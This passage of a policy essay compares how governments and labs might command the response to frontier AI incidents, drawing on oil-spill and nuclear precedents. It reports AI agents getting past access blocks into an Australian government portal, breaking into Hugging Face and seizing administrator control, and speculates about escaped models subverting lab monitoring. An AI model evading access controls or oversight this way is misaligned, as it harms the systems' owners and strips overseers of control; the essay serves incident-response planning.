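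Other provisions could help a lab prepare. The NSA and several departments had 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies, covering threat intelligence, joint tests, staff vetting and data-centre security. The personnel office was to start work on a reserve of outside AI experts for the government to call on. Both could help during an incident, but neither gives anyone the power to direct a lab's response.

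The memorandum also bans unlawful surveillance. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, says it pays "lip service" to civil liberties. The criticism matters because a lab may be reluctant to give an intelligence agency logs that contain customers' conversations. The lab could remove most of that material first, but that would take time.

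### The Pentagon's conflicting roles

The Pentagon buys AI from the labs and is fighting Anthropic in court over the company's exclusion from military systems. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who is designing the federal reporting process, also wrote the memo behind that exclusion.

A lab might reasonably worry that the Pentagon would use a candid report against it. The June memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, although agencies can grant waivers of up to a year. One of those policies is that the government's AI should be reliable and controllable, so a lab that reported five escapes could be giving the Pentagon evidence for cancelling its contract. A rival that had looked less carefully would have nothing to report. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, thinks officials are determined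 to prevent another dispute like the one with Anthropic, which will not reassure the labs.

The conflict could also work in a lab's favour. If the military relied on a model, its officials might be slow to call an incident serious, because a shutdown would interrupt their operations. The government may also acquire a financial interest. By June, officials had reportedly held early talks with AI companies about buying shares (Buntz, 2026, *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*). A government that owned part of a lab would lose money if it took the lab's best model off the market.

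There are still good reasons to involve the Pentagon. It includes the NSA, has long experience handling secret reports, and needs to know quickly if a model on its own networks is unsafe. No public evidence shows that Michael has misused an incident report. But labs will decide how much to disclose before they know whether they can trust the process, and Anthropic has more reason than most to be cautious.

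Michael could reduce the problem by designing a reporting process for another agency to run. CISA or CAISI could receive the reports and promptly pass on anything the Pentagon needed to protect its own systems. A written rule would bar contracting officials and government lawyers from using the rest against the company. The rule should not protect a lab that hides an incident, and it should leave the Pentagon free to act on evidence it finds on its own. Aviation already works this way, with NASA receiving pilots' reports.

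## When states and other countries also have a claim

State and foreign governments, as well as Washington, may want to give orders in an AI incident. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines got past repeated access blocks and into non-public parts of an Australian government website, according to the AI Incident Database. The company was in California and the victim was in Australia, and if the model had been running on rented servers in Ireland, the Irish police and the European Union might also have had a claim.

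A government can usually enforce its orders only against people and machines in its own territory. In that example, Australia could disconnect its website and Irish police might be able to seize the servers, but American officials would be best placed to make OpenAI's staff stop the model. No treaty appears to settle which government should lead.

Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed how ready 24 countries were for the risks of advanced AI. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses, and cross-border information exchange was among the most obvious gaps. The assessment used public information, so it could have missed secret arrangements between governments.

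### The governor of California

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters in California, and in an emergency the state's governor may have clearer power to give them orders than the president does. The California Emergency Services Act lets the governor proclaim a state of emergency when people and property in the state are in extreme peril and the danger is likely to be too much for any one city or county. The act's list of possible causes includes cyberterrorism and "other conditions", which could cover an escaped model that no terrorist controls.

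The governor can then issue orders with the force of law, use the state's general power to protect health and safety, and commandeer private property or personnel for reasonable payment. In March 2020, Governor Gavin Newsom used the act to order most Californians to stay at home, closing businesses across the state. An order for one lab to switch off one model would be far narrower. Anyone who wilfully disobeys risks six months in jail and a $1,000 fine, though a lab would probably worry more about a judge enforcing the order.

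No governor appears to have used the act against an AI company. An agent shutting down hospitals in Los Angeles would be a strong case for using it. The Hugging Face breach probably wouldn't have qualified, because it put nobody in the state in extreme peril. The theft of a model's weights is harder to judge, because the danger may be serious but nobody knows where the harm will occur. The order would be less useful against a lab with most of its staff and servers in another state.

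California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, has much less power than the governor. It may pass a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency, after considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. SB 53 does not let it inspect a lab or switch off a model. But it coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes, and its warning centre has staff on duty all night, so a lab that called at night would reach someone who knew how to contact the governor. It is less certain that this person would understand the report. Ziosi includes how to sort incident reports by urgency among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks.

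A valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Suppose a governor orders a lab to switch off a model, but the Pentagon has placed a priority order under the Defense Production Act that requires the lab to keep supplying the model. The lab can't obey both, so the federal order would normally prevail. If the Pentagon had only asked the lab to keep the model running, the lab would have to obey the governor.

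A presidential order alone would not remove California's rules. President Trump issued an executive order on state AI laws in December 2025, but those laws generally stand unless Congress overrides them, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). However, SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard in place of its own. The process that Emil Michael is designing for the Super Intelligence Force might eventually qualify, which would spare a lab from filing two reports.

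The governor's power would therefore be most useful when the federal government agreed that a model should be shut down but had no quick legal way to order it. Using the power would be risky if the two governments disagreed. California also couldn't order the Pentagon to stop running its own copy of the model, because a state can't regulate federal operations.

### What the EU's AI Office can order

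The AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, about three weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Office can use several measures against a company:

| Measure | What it involves | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | The company hands over documents or answers questions | A written request that gives reasons and a deadline |
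| Evaluation | Officials or outside experts test the model, if necessary with access to its source code | The company's information is not enough, or the Office suspects a risk on a European scale |
| Mitigation | The company adds safeguards | An evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | The company limits the model's availability in the EU or takes it off the market | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
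| Fine | The company pays a penalty, which can rise with its worldwide turnover | The company has had a chance to respond to preliminary findings |

The act calls the mitigation and restriction measures "requests", but a company that ignores one can face the fine. The Office may first hold a "structured dialogue", in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

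The act sets no deadline for finishing an evaluation and doesn't seem to require the Office to finish one before restricting a model. The Office must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before it imposes a restriction, but in an urgent case it can act first and hear the company afterwards. In theory, the Office could therefore act within days, but a young regulator facing a large American company would probably take weeks or months.

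That is too slow to contain an agent, but fast enough to affect whether the lab can resume selling the model in Europe, and a lab that wants European customers has a strong reason to cooperate. Still, withdrawing the model from the European market would not stop a test in San Francisco, and recalling it would not retrieve stolen weights.

The Office's authority over unreleased models is also doubtful. The act mostly exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and that exemption seems to cover the unreleased models that broke into Hugging Face. The Office opened an investigation into OpenAI's disclosure anyway, so it evidently takes a broad view of its role.

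The AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and it leaves each member state responsible for its own national security. A commercial model remains covered even if an army also uses it. If a rogue AI agent attacked French power stations, the French government would run the emergency response under its own laws, and the AI Office would deal with the company that made the model.

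### Britain's crisis committee

In a national emergency, British ministers and senior officials meet in a committee known as COBR, after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. The prime minister or the minister whose department leads on that kind of emergency usually chairs it. COBR has no legal powers of its own, but the ministers who attend do. Its decisions can therefore become orders much more quickly than those of an American coordination group, whose members mostly lack power over a company.

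If ordinary laws are too weak or too slow, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make emergency regulations, which can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including banning activities and taking property. The emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or the security of the United Kingdom, and the regulations must be proportionate to it. A senior minister can make them alone if waiting for the King's formal approval would cause serious delay. The regulations last at most 30 days, and they expire seven days after they reach Parliament unless both Houses approve them, although the government can make new ones.

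Ministers did not use these powers even during the Covid pandemic, so nobody knows how well they would work against an AI company. They would be most useful against Google DeepMind, whose headquarters is in London. If a San Francisco lab's model were attacking British hospitals, ministers could have British networks disconnected and British servers seized, but they would have to ask the US government or the lab to stop it at its source.

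The AI Security Institute, a research body inside the UK's technology department, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with companies. It can advise ministers on how dangerous a model is but can't order a company to hand over the model or switch it off. Separating advice from decisions makes sense, and ministers would have an obvious team to ask, which the president's advisers lack. But like CAISI, the institute might never have seen a research model before it escaped.

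### China's emergency plan

China's February 2025 National Emergency Response Plan lists "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as a danger to monitor. Separate, non-binding guidelines from September 2025 describe how providers of generative AI should respond to incidents, as Zhang and colleagues explain. The guidelines sort incidents into four levels of severity and ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and hidden backdoors in models. Providers should prepare for emergencies, monitor for them, act quickly when one occurs and review their own response afterwards.

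The national plan's general rules are clearer about command. The county usually leads the response to an ordinary incident, the city a larger one, and the province the two most serious kinds, though the central government can step in. At each level, the local Communist Party committee and government command together. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI companies, is based in Hangzhou, so the leaders of Zhejiang province would presumably command the response to a major incident there. The company would carry out their orders, and regulators can suspend an AI service that breaks the rules and fails to correct the problem.

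China has therefore gone further than the United States in deciding who gives the orders, but that doesn't ensure the orders would be good. A provincial leader is unlikely to know more about an escaped model than California's governor, and a system that assigns command by place has trouble with an agent running in three provinces at once. Zhang and colleagues also find that China's current measures mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that its preparations for an AI catastrophe remain underdeveloped.

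In early 2026 an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. China's national cyber emergency team warned that it might misunderstand its users and delete their emails or other important data. Central regulators soon restricted its use at state-owned companies and government agencies. Restricting an agent in organisations the state already controls is much easier than stopping one that has escaped from a private lab.

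### Whether Australia needs an AI crisis plan

Australia's National AI Plan, published in December 2025, says the country will handle AI incidents within its existing crisis framework. Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors think this is a mistake. In Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, they point out that the framework assigns a leader to each listed hazard but doesn't list AI. Officials might therefore fall back on the arrangements for cyber incidents, in which the cybersecurity minister leads and the Department of Home Affairs coordinates.

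Like the American severity scale, those arrangements would not cover a model that guides someone through making a biological weapon. Grundy and Sadler worry that the government would then call in the wrong people and follow the wrong procedures. They want a separate plan that puts AI developers and data-centre operators in contact with Australia's crisis coordinators before an incident and specifies who can authorise steps such as restricting a model or isolating a system. They also want Australia's critical infrastructure law to cover high-end AI computing.

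The breach of the Medicare statistics portal only partly supports their case. For Australia it was fairly clearly a cyber incident, because a model had accessed files without authorization, so the existing arrangements fitted. Officials couldn't use them promptly because OpenAI did not notify Services Australia, the responsible agency, until September 10, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Some of the later delay may have been the government's fault, as Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts revealed delays in Canberra.

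The two sides also disagreed about what the model had done. OpenAI said the model had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had also written files to an internal server, a claim investigators were still checking in late September, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). Neither side had evidence that the model had seen personal medical records. Australia could examine its own server, but OpenAI had the model's logs.

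*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Albanese described the breach in a speech to the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the late disclosure. A prime minister's complaint doesn't oblige an American lab to hand over its records, though it can embarrass the company. Three other Australian government systems may also have been compromised, so Australia may need OpenAI's help for some time.

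Grundy and Sadler are right that officials should settle roles and meet the labs before a crisis. Their case for an entirely separate plan is weaker, because many AI incidents will look like ordinary hacking for the first few hours, and officials with two plans could waste time arguing about which one applies. Adding an AI section to the existing framework, with a named leader for incidents that aren't cyberattacks, might achieve most of what Grundy and Sadler want. Either version should include a working phone number at each major lab.

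### The channel between Washington and Beijing

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20, 2026, and proposed an alert system for AI incidents, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The talks did not cover the contentious American export controls on chips. Within a week, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, both governments announced plans to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from the two sides, except that the White House calls the technology SI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) said the Chinese statement gave few details.

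A near-miss at sea may have encouraged the channel between the United States and China. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?"), a 2026 commentary from the Chinese outlet Huxiu, retells a CNN report from September 18. During the war with Iran that spring, an analyst with US special operations forces used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship and got a report that it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American aircraft had taken off and troops were preparing to board when a senior analyst realised that the report was baseless. Neither government has publicly linked this episode to the channel, so the evidence for a connection is mainly the timing.

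In November Bessent said the US and China had agreed on a direct way for each government to alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

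The day before the Shenzhen summit opened, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert. The Treasury, under Bessent, leads for the United States, but Huxiu reported in September that no Chinese body had clearly taken responsibility for the channel. The two sides had also not agreed on who decides whether an incident is a serious threat to national security, or whether one government can set the threshold alone. As of December 2026, neither government appears to have published answers to these questions.

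The Treasury is also an odd place for the American end of the line, because labs are supposed to report incidents to other bodies, such as the Super Intelligence Force and CISA. If an OpenAI agent broke into a power company in Shanghai, OpenAI would have to notice and tell one of these bodies, which would have to tell the Treasury, which could then call Beijing. Any of them might hesitate, since a warning could reveal what an unreleased model can do, and the power company might well find the agent before any warning arrived.

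The channel may be most useful for saying that an intrusion is not a deliberate attack. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria for alerts, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. A government that was attacking would also say it was an accident, so the caller would need to offer some evidence. A list of the internet addresses the agent was using would help the victim block it and reveal little about the model. Sharing such a list would fit the suggestion by Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution that cooperation could begin with limited, non-sensitive technical information.

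### Secrecy in Washington, a report in Brussels

Suppose a foreign intelligence service steals the weights of a model that an American lab sells in Europe. The NSA is watching the thief and tells the lab to keep quiet. But the lab has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which gives it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office.

The lab's lawyers would need to find out whether the NSA is making a request or relying on a legal power. If it is only a request, as the NSA's reported request about cryptography research apparently was, the European duty to report still applies in full. If the NSA has shared classified details about the thief, staff with security clearances could commit a crime by passing them on. But the lab's own knowledge that its weights are missing would not normally be classified, so the lab could report the theft and leave out what the NSA told it.

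American officials have other ways to keep some details of the theft secret. A court can forbid the lab to reveal that investigators have demanded its records, and export controls may limit what technical information it can send abroad. Neither clearly lets officials hide the theft itself. They could ask a judge to forbid any disclosure, but the First Amendment makes such orders difficult to get.

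The AI Act has no exception for a secrecy order from a foreign government. Its national-security exclusion would not apply either, because the stolen model is on sale to the public. The act requires European regulators to protect confidential information and national-security interests, so a report to the AI Office need not become public. The NSA might still fear a leak if the Office shared the report with authorities in several member states.

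A short, confidential report would probably satisfy both governments. The lab could name the model and the date of the theft, and add details later, which the Code allows. The lab should tell the NSA before sending the report, so that American officials can ask the Commission directly to limit who sees it.

If an American judge forbade any disclosure, the lab would probably obey. Its executives could be punished for contempt of court within days, whereas a European fine would take months and the Commission might reduce it because of the judge's order. Washington would then control the response in practice, even though the lab would still be breaking European law.

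A few days of silence about stolen weights may be tolerable, because most Europeans could do little with the warning. Silence would be much harder to justify if the lab's own AI agent were inside a hospital network in Lyon, because the staff would need to know immediately what they were dealing with. American officials should therefore limit any secrecy order to a few days, and no order should ever stop a lab from warning the victims of an attack in progress.

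## Choosing between company command, government command and shared command

Congress and federal regulators have already decided who commands when a private company's accident endangers the public in other industries. After a serious oil spill, a federal officer directs the company that caused it. In an accident at a nuclear plant, the company keeps running the reactor while a regulator monitors it and can issue orders. The government rarely does the physical work in either industry, because the company has the equipment and the people who know how to use it. A frontier lab has the same advantage, so oil and nuclear power are closer comparisons than a wildfire, where each partner in a unified command brings its own fire engines.

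### The officer who can direct the polluter

The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. Under the U.S. Code's *Oil and hazardous substance liability*, the president may either direct a company's response to an ordinary spill or only monitor that response. If the spill is a substantial threat to public health or welfare, the president "shall direct" all federal, state and private efforts to remove it.

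Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a federal on-scene coordinator directs the response to an oil or chemical spill, and first judges how serious the threat is. FEMA's *Lesson 3 Objectives*, a training page, calls this officer "the federal incident commander". The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) leads inland and the Coast Guard leads on the coast, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oil and Chemical Spills*. The Coast Guard chooses its coordinators before any spill happens, so the captain responsible for a port already knows who would direct the response there. The captain also oversees the local plan.

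The company that caused the spill normally does the cleanup and pays for it. If it disobeys an order without good reason, it risks a penalty of up to $25,000 a day, before adjustments for inflation, or three times what its refusal cost the government's spill fund. The coordinator can also hire someone else, pay them from the fund and send the company the bill.

The company must report a spill immediately, and a person in charge who fails to do so can go to prison for up to five years. Prosecutors generally can't use the report against the individual who made it. No federal law gives a lab's engineers that duty or that protection.

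In an oil spill response, the company sits in the unified command with a federal and a state coordinator. Unlike two fire chiefs, these partners are not equals. *Decision-Making Within the Unified Command*, a 2010 draft staff paper from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, explains that the federal coordinator has the final say when they disagree.

### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

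On April 20, 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 workers. Oil flowed into the sea until July 15. The U.S. Coast Guard's *National Incident Commander's Report* (2010) puts the total at about 4.9 million barrels.

The Coast Guard's regional commander, Admiral Mary Landry, soon became the federal coordinator. On April 29 the Coast Guard declared the country's first "spill of national significance", and a day later its commandant, Admiral Thad Allen, became national incident commander. The job itself carried no power to command BP. Allen already had that power as commandant, and he kept it after leaving that post on May 25 only because the Secretary of Homeland Security, Janet Napolitano, had delegated it to him separately. In an AI incident, a government could easily appoint a national commander without checking what powers the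 job carries.

During the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, BP controlled the robots working on the well, 5,000 feet under water, and the ships above it. Officials insisted that the government was in charge from the start, but some Coast Guard responders later said they had been more like observers during the first attempts to stop the leak.

The agency that regulated offshore drilling had at most five people at BP's headquarters in Houston, according to *Stopping the Spill*, another National Commission staff paper. One of them worked more than 80 hours a week and still missed over half of the engineering meetings. When senior officials asked what the agency would do if the government took over, two employees each said it would hire a major oil company.

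Relying on BP was most dangerous where its interests differed from the public's. BP's penalty depended on how many barrels it spilled, and BP controlled access to the only place where anyone could measure the flow. Its early estimate was 1,000 barrels a day, which government scientists raised to 5,000 on April 28. In late May, BP tried on three consecutive days to force the oil back down by pumping heavy mud into the well, and failed each time. BP's head of engineering later said this was unlikely to work if the flow exceeded 15,000 barrels a day. In July, a government scientist estimated the flow at 55,000. In 2012, BP agreed to plead guilty to obstructing Congress, admitting that an executive had given false information about the flow.

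The government then took firmer control. On the night of the last attempt, a regulator and a Coast Guard admiral walked into a closed BP meeting and said they had a right to be there. Scientists working with Energy Secretary Steven Chu, who had no formal role in the national spill plan, began testing BP's proposals against worst-case scenarios. From June 19, BP had to submit every containment decision for review, and from July 8 it needed Allen's personal approval for the most important ones. Allen issued 17 directives in all.

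On July 15, BP closed a new cap on the well. Both sides worried that the pressure would push oil sideways into the rock and up through the sea floor, so they had agreed beforehand on what to do at each pressure:

- Below 6,000 pounds per square inch, BP would reopen the well within six hours.
- Between 6,000 and 7,500, the test could run for 24 hours.
- Above 7,500, it could run for the full 48.

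The pressure reading was about 6,600 psi. The government's science advisers concluded that the well was leaking underground and that BP should reopen it. Admiral Kevin Cook, Allen's representative in Houston, reminded the decision-makers that the agreed rules allowed the cap to stay shut for a day. Overnight, a government scientist, Paul Hsieh, used a phone photograph of the pressure data to build a model that explained the reading without a serious leak. BP also argued for keeping the cap shut, and it stayed shut.

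The government's experts had therefore nearly put oil back into the Gulf, but a rule written in a calmer moment gave them time to find their mistake. A lab and the government could agree on similar rules before a dangerous test, such as how long a run may continue after an unexplained alert and which findings would end it immediately.

The arrangement failed politically. When a Coast Guard admiral called BP "our partner" at a press conference, Napolitano immediately corrected her. Allen wrote that the public and many officials never accepted the role the law gives the polluter. The governors of all five Gulf states took over as their state's coordinator at some point, and Louisiana's decisions slowed because each had to go through the governor's office. After an AI attack, the public would probably be just as unhappy to see the lab's executives in the command post.

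### Why the licensee keeps running the reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must license both the company that runs a nuclear plant and each operator at the reactor's controls. Those operators stay at the controls during an accident. The NRC has resident inspectors at each plant, and its headquarters can follow the plant's data. The NRC can issue an order that takes effect at once, but it treats directing the operators as a last resort.

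One reason to leave command of a reactor emergency with the plant's operators is that the fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so someone must keep cooling it, preferably someone who has practised in a simulator of that control room. An official giving instructions by phone could easily make things worse. This reason is weaker for AI, since stopping a model doesn't usually create a new hazard unless a hospital or an army depends on it.

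The licensee also has no command outside its site. It recommends measures to protect the neighbours, but state and local officials decide whether to evacuate them.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open in Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. When the company, Metropolitan Edison, phoned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regional office, it reached an answering service because the office hadn't opened yet.

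The worst confusion came two days later. A helicopter measured high radiation directly above one of the plant's vents, and NRC officials near Washington mistook it for a reading taken outside the site. They recommended an evacuation, but state officials doubted it was necessary. Governor Dick Thornburgh phoned the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, who knew little more than Thornburgh did. Thornburgh first told people within ten miles to stay indoors, then advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. About 140,000 people left, far more than he had advised to leave.

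That afternoon President Carter sent Harold Denton, a senior NRC official, to the plant. Denton didn't take over the controls, but Thornburgh and reporters now had a single federal expert to turn to. The NRC continued to make mistakes. Its staff spent the weekend worrying that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor would explode, until they realised it contained too little oxygen.

A commission led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, published its findings that October. According to Time's *Energy*, it concluded that the NRC had responded "in an atmosphere of uncertainty" with "ill-defined" actions. The commission also found that Metropolitan Edison's operator training met the NRC's standards, but that those standards were "shallow". The NRC proposed to fine the company $155,000, the most the law allowed.

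Kemeny's commission wanted the licensee, not the government, to remain responsible for managing the plant in all circumstances, including accidents. It wanted the regulator to make sure that licensees were competent to do so.

The rules that followed made clear who had to do what. A 1980 reorganisation gave the NRC's chairman alone the emergency powers that five commissioners had shared. New regulations that year required plants to sort emergencies into four classes, to be able to alert state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring one, and to plan protective measures for everyone within about ten miles. Plants also had to hold regular exercises with those authorities. Since 1983, operators have been allowed to break the terms of their licence in an emergency if doing so is necessary to protect the public and a licensed senior operator approves. A similar rule could allow a lab's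 duty engineer to stop a training run.

### What each system takes for granted

Both systems depend on conditions that frontier AI mostly lacks:

| Condition | Offshore oil | Nuclear power | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A licence | The company needs a lease and a permit for each well | The plant and its operators each need one | No federal licence to train or run a model |
| Inspectors on site | They visit rigs | They work at every plant | None with a legal right to be there |
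| A known hazard | Oil, which responders can measure in barrels | Radiation, which instruments detect | It varies by model, and the lab may not know it |
| A fixed location | One well or ship | One plant | An agent can spread to other servers, and stolen weights can be anywhere |
| A party that pays | The polluter, with a federal fund behind it | The plant's insurance and an industry pool, together about $16 billion | Whoever a court finds liable |

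Congress could let a federal officer direct a lab after a serious control incident without requiring anybody to get a licence before training a model. The NRC's authority rests largely on licences, and the June 2026 executive order on AI rules out a compulsory one. But a spill itself gives the Coast Guard power to direct the cleanup, and that power applies to the ship's owner whether or not the owner ever needed an American permit.

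Inspectors would be harder to do without. Chu's scientists needed weeks to learn enough about deepwater wells to challenge BP, but an AI agent might finish its attack in hours. Wasil and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the government place auditors with privileged access to security information inside labs, modelled on the NRC's resident inspectors. Such an inspector would at least know whom to ask. But inspectors can grow too friendly with the company they inspect, so the agency would need to rotate them, as the NRC does.

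The first official estimates in both accidents were badly wrong, even though oil and radiation are familiar hazards. A commander at a lab would have even less information, because no instrument measures how dangerous an escaped model is. This makes it more important that someone other than the lab produce the estimate. A lab that might face lawsuits has a reason to underestimate what its agents did, just as BP had a reason to underestimate the flow of oil.

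The government could assign a coordinator to each major lab. The Coast Guard assigns its coordinators by port, but that would make little sense for software. A lab's coordinator would follow the incident wherever the AI agent went, and would have met the lab's security staff beforehand.

Money affects command too. By September 19, 2010, BP had reportedly spent more than $9.5 billion on the response, so officials could order expensive measures without first asking Congress for money. The largest labs might be able to pay for a response on a similar scale, but a smaller company could go bankrupt. Even the oil fund could spend only $1 billion on one spill, which Allen thought was clearly inadequate.

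Ortega argues that frontier AI belongs with nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens, because the worst accident in any of them could kill thousands of people within months. This is a good reason to take reporting and preparation as seriously as those industries do. The comparison is less useful for deciding who should command, which depends on who can stop the accident and whether their interests match the public's.

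### Leaving the lab in command

Kemeny's recommendation is the best precedent for company command. The people who run a dangerous system every day should manage its accidents and know that nobody else will do it for them. If an official might take over at any moment, executives may wait for instructions or blame the official afterwards. A lab that can't hand over the problem has more reason to train its staff and build a shutdown mechanism that works.

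But the commission trusted licensees on the condition that a regulator check their competence. The NRC now examines operators, watches exercises and can close a plant that isn't ready. No agency does any of this for AI labs. Even with a regulator, Metropolitan Edison's operators misunderstood the accident for hours.

A defender of company command could accept all this and answer that the government should set standards for labs, since it has nobody better to put in charge. That answer seems right for the first hours of an incident. It is less convincing for decisions in which the lab has a stake, such as how much harm to admit, whom to warn and when to restart, because competence may not make a company more trustworthy on those decisions.

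### Putting a federal official in charge

The people at risk never agreed to rely on the lab's judgement, and they can't dismiss its chief executive. A federal commander answers to a president they can vote out, and has no revenue to lose from a shutdown. If the lab's agents have spread across three cloud providers and a rival's network, a federal commander could also deal with all of those companies at once, which no lab can do. If an insider has sabotaged the model, or the agents have taken over the lab's monitoring, the lab's staff may not know which of their systems to trust.

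The example of the oil regulators in Houston suggests that an official who has to ask the company what every reading means is in command only formally. Officials who do have real power may misuse it. After the August ruling that the administration had retaliated against Anthropic, a lab could reasonably fear that a government commander would use an incident to punish it for an earlier dispute.

Officials can get some of the expertise they need from a company's competitors. On July 13, 2010, Exxon and Shell pointed out risks to the well that neither BP nor the government had considered, and Allen delayed the test for a day while experts checked them. But BP thought its competitors had a conflict of interest, and some of them spoke cautiously because they feared legal trouble. Rival AI labs could give similar advice, but a lab would be even more reluctant to show a rival how its best model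 works.

Misuse of government command is harder to fix. Requiring the commander to give written reasons and providing quick access to a judge would help, but would also slow the commander down. Full government command therefore seems worth its risks only when a lab can't or won't act, or when the incident involves several labs.

### Sharing command, with one side able to decide

Under an arrangement like the Coast Guard's, the lab's engineers would do the work and a federal coordinator would make the final decisions. The coordinator would see the logs as they came in, and the lab would learn what the intelligence agencies knew. Ortega proposes something close to this, in which a company would notify a government agency within 24 hours and the agency would coordinate an emergency containment where appropriate. An AI agent can do a great deal in 24 hours, so the lab should notify the agency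 as soon as it suspects a serious control incident, even if it knows little else.

Shared command can also leave nobody clearly responsible. Some Coast Guard members in the Gulf reported to BP employees. Each of BP's plans for the well went to officials in Houston, then to regulators in Louisiana, and then to the admiral. Three rounds of approval were tolerable for an operation that took days to prepare, but they would be far too slow against an AI agent.

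Shared command doesn't require the lab and the coordinator to approve every step together. The lab could stop anything without asking. The coordinator could order it to stop more, preserve evidence and warn victims, and the lab would need the coordinator's agreement to restart the systems involved. Officials couldn't dictate how engineers carried out a shutdown unless the engineers' method was failing. They also couldn't make a lab keep a model running, which would remove one temptation to misuse the coordinator's role.

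Shared command seems best, mainly because it gives the government the decisions that a lab has the most reason to get wrong. It would require an act of Congress. Without one, a coordinator would have a national title but no power to give the company orders, a position that Allen narrowly avoided.

### Ending the emergency

Allen declared BP's well dead on September 19, 2010, two months after the oil stopped flowing, but the cleanup went on for years. Under the U.S. Code's *Consultation on removal actions* (1990), the president, not the polluter, decides when a cleanup is complete, after consulting the governors of the affected states. A state may still require more work under its own laws. When BP announced in April 2014 that active cleanup of Louisiana's coast had ended, the Coast Guard replied that the response was not over.

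Separately from the spill response, the Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling throughout the Gulf in May 2010, including by companies not involved in the spill. A judge blocked the order in June for being too broad. The department issued a revised one in July and lifted it in October. After a serious AI incident, officials might want every lab to pause a certain kind of test. They would need legal authority to order the pause and evidence that the other labs shared the problem.

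At Three Mile Island, Thornburgh withdrew his advice to pregnant women and small children on April 9, 1979, after consulting the NRC. The damaged reactor never ran again. Its undamaged twin, Unit 1, was shut for refuelling on the day of the accident and was nearly ready to restart. That summer the NRC ordered the company to keep it shut until after public hearings.

The hearings took years, partly because some operators had cheated on their licensing exams. In a non-binding vote in 1982, residents of three nearby counties opposed the restart by about two to one. The NRC approved it in May 1985 by four votes to one. The reactor started up that October, after the Supreme Court declined to intervene, having been idle for more than six years.

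The NRC kept a reactor with nothing wrong with it shut for six years because it doubted the company, and the cheating suggests those doubts were justified. The same reasoning applies to a lab that shuts down one misbehaving model but keeps running others from the same family, trained by the same people under the same controls. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, when it widened its shutdown to related models. The NRC's pace would not suit AI, because a model can be obsolete within a year and a lab would treat a six-year review as a ban. A reviewer could have a few days to decide on a halted test and a few weeks for a whole model, with an extension only if a judge agreed.

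The NRC also has a simpler rule for individual reactors. Operators must shut down a reactor that exceeds one of the safety limits in its licence, and the company can't restart it until the NRC agrees. Because the limits are known in advance, nobody has to argue during an emergency about whether the regulator has a say. A lab's limits might include an agent taking administrator-level control of a system or reaching an outside network without permission. On July 5, 2026, OpenAI's responders found that an agent had taken administrator-level control. Under such a rule, the company would have needed an outsider's approval to restart its tests two days later.

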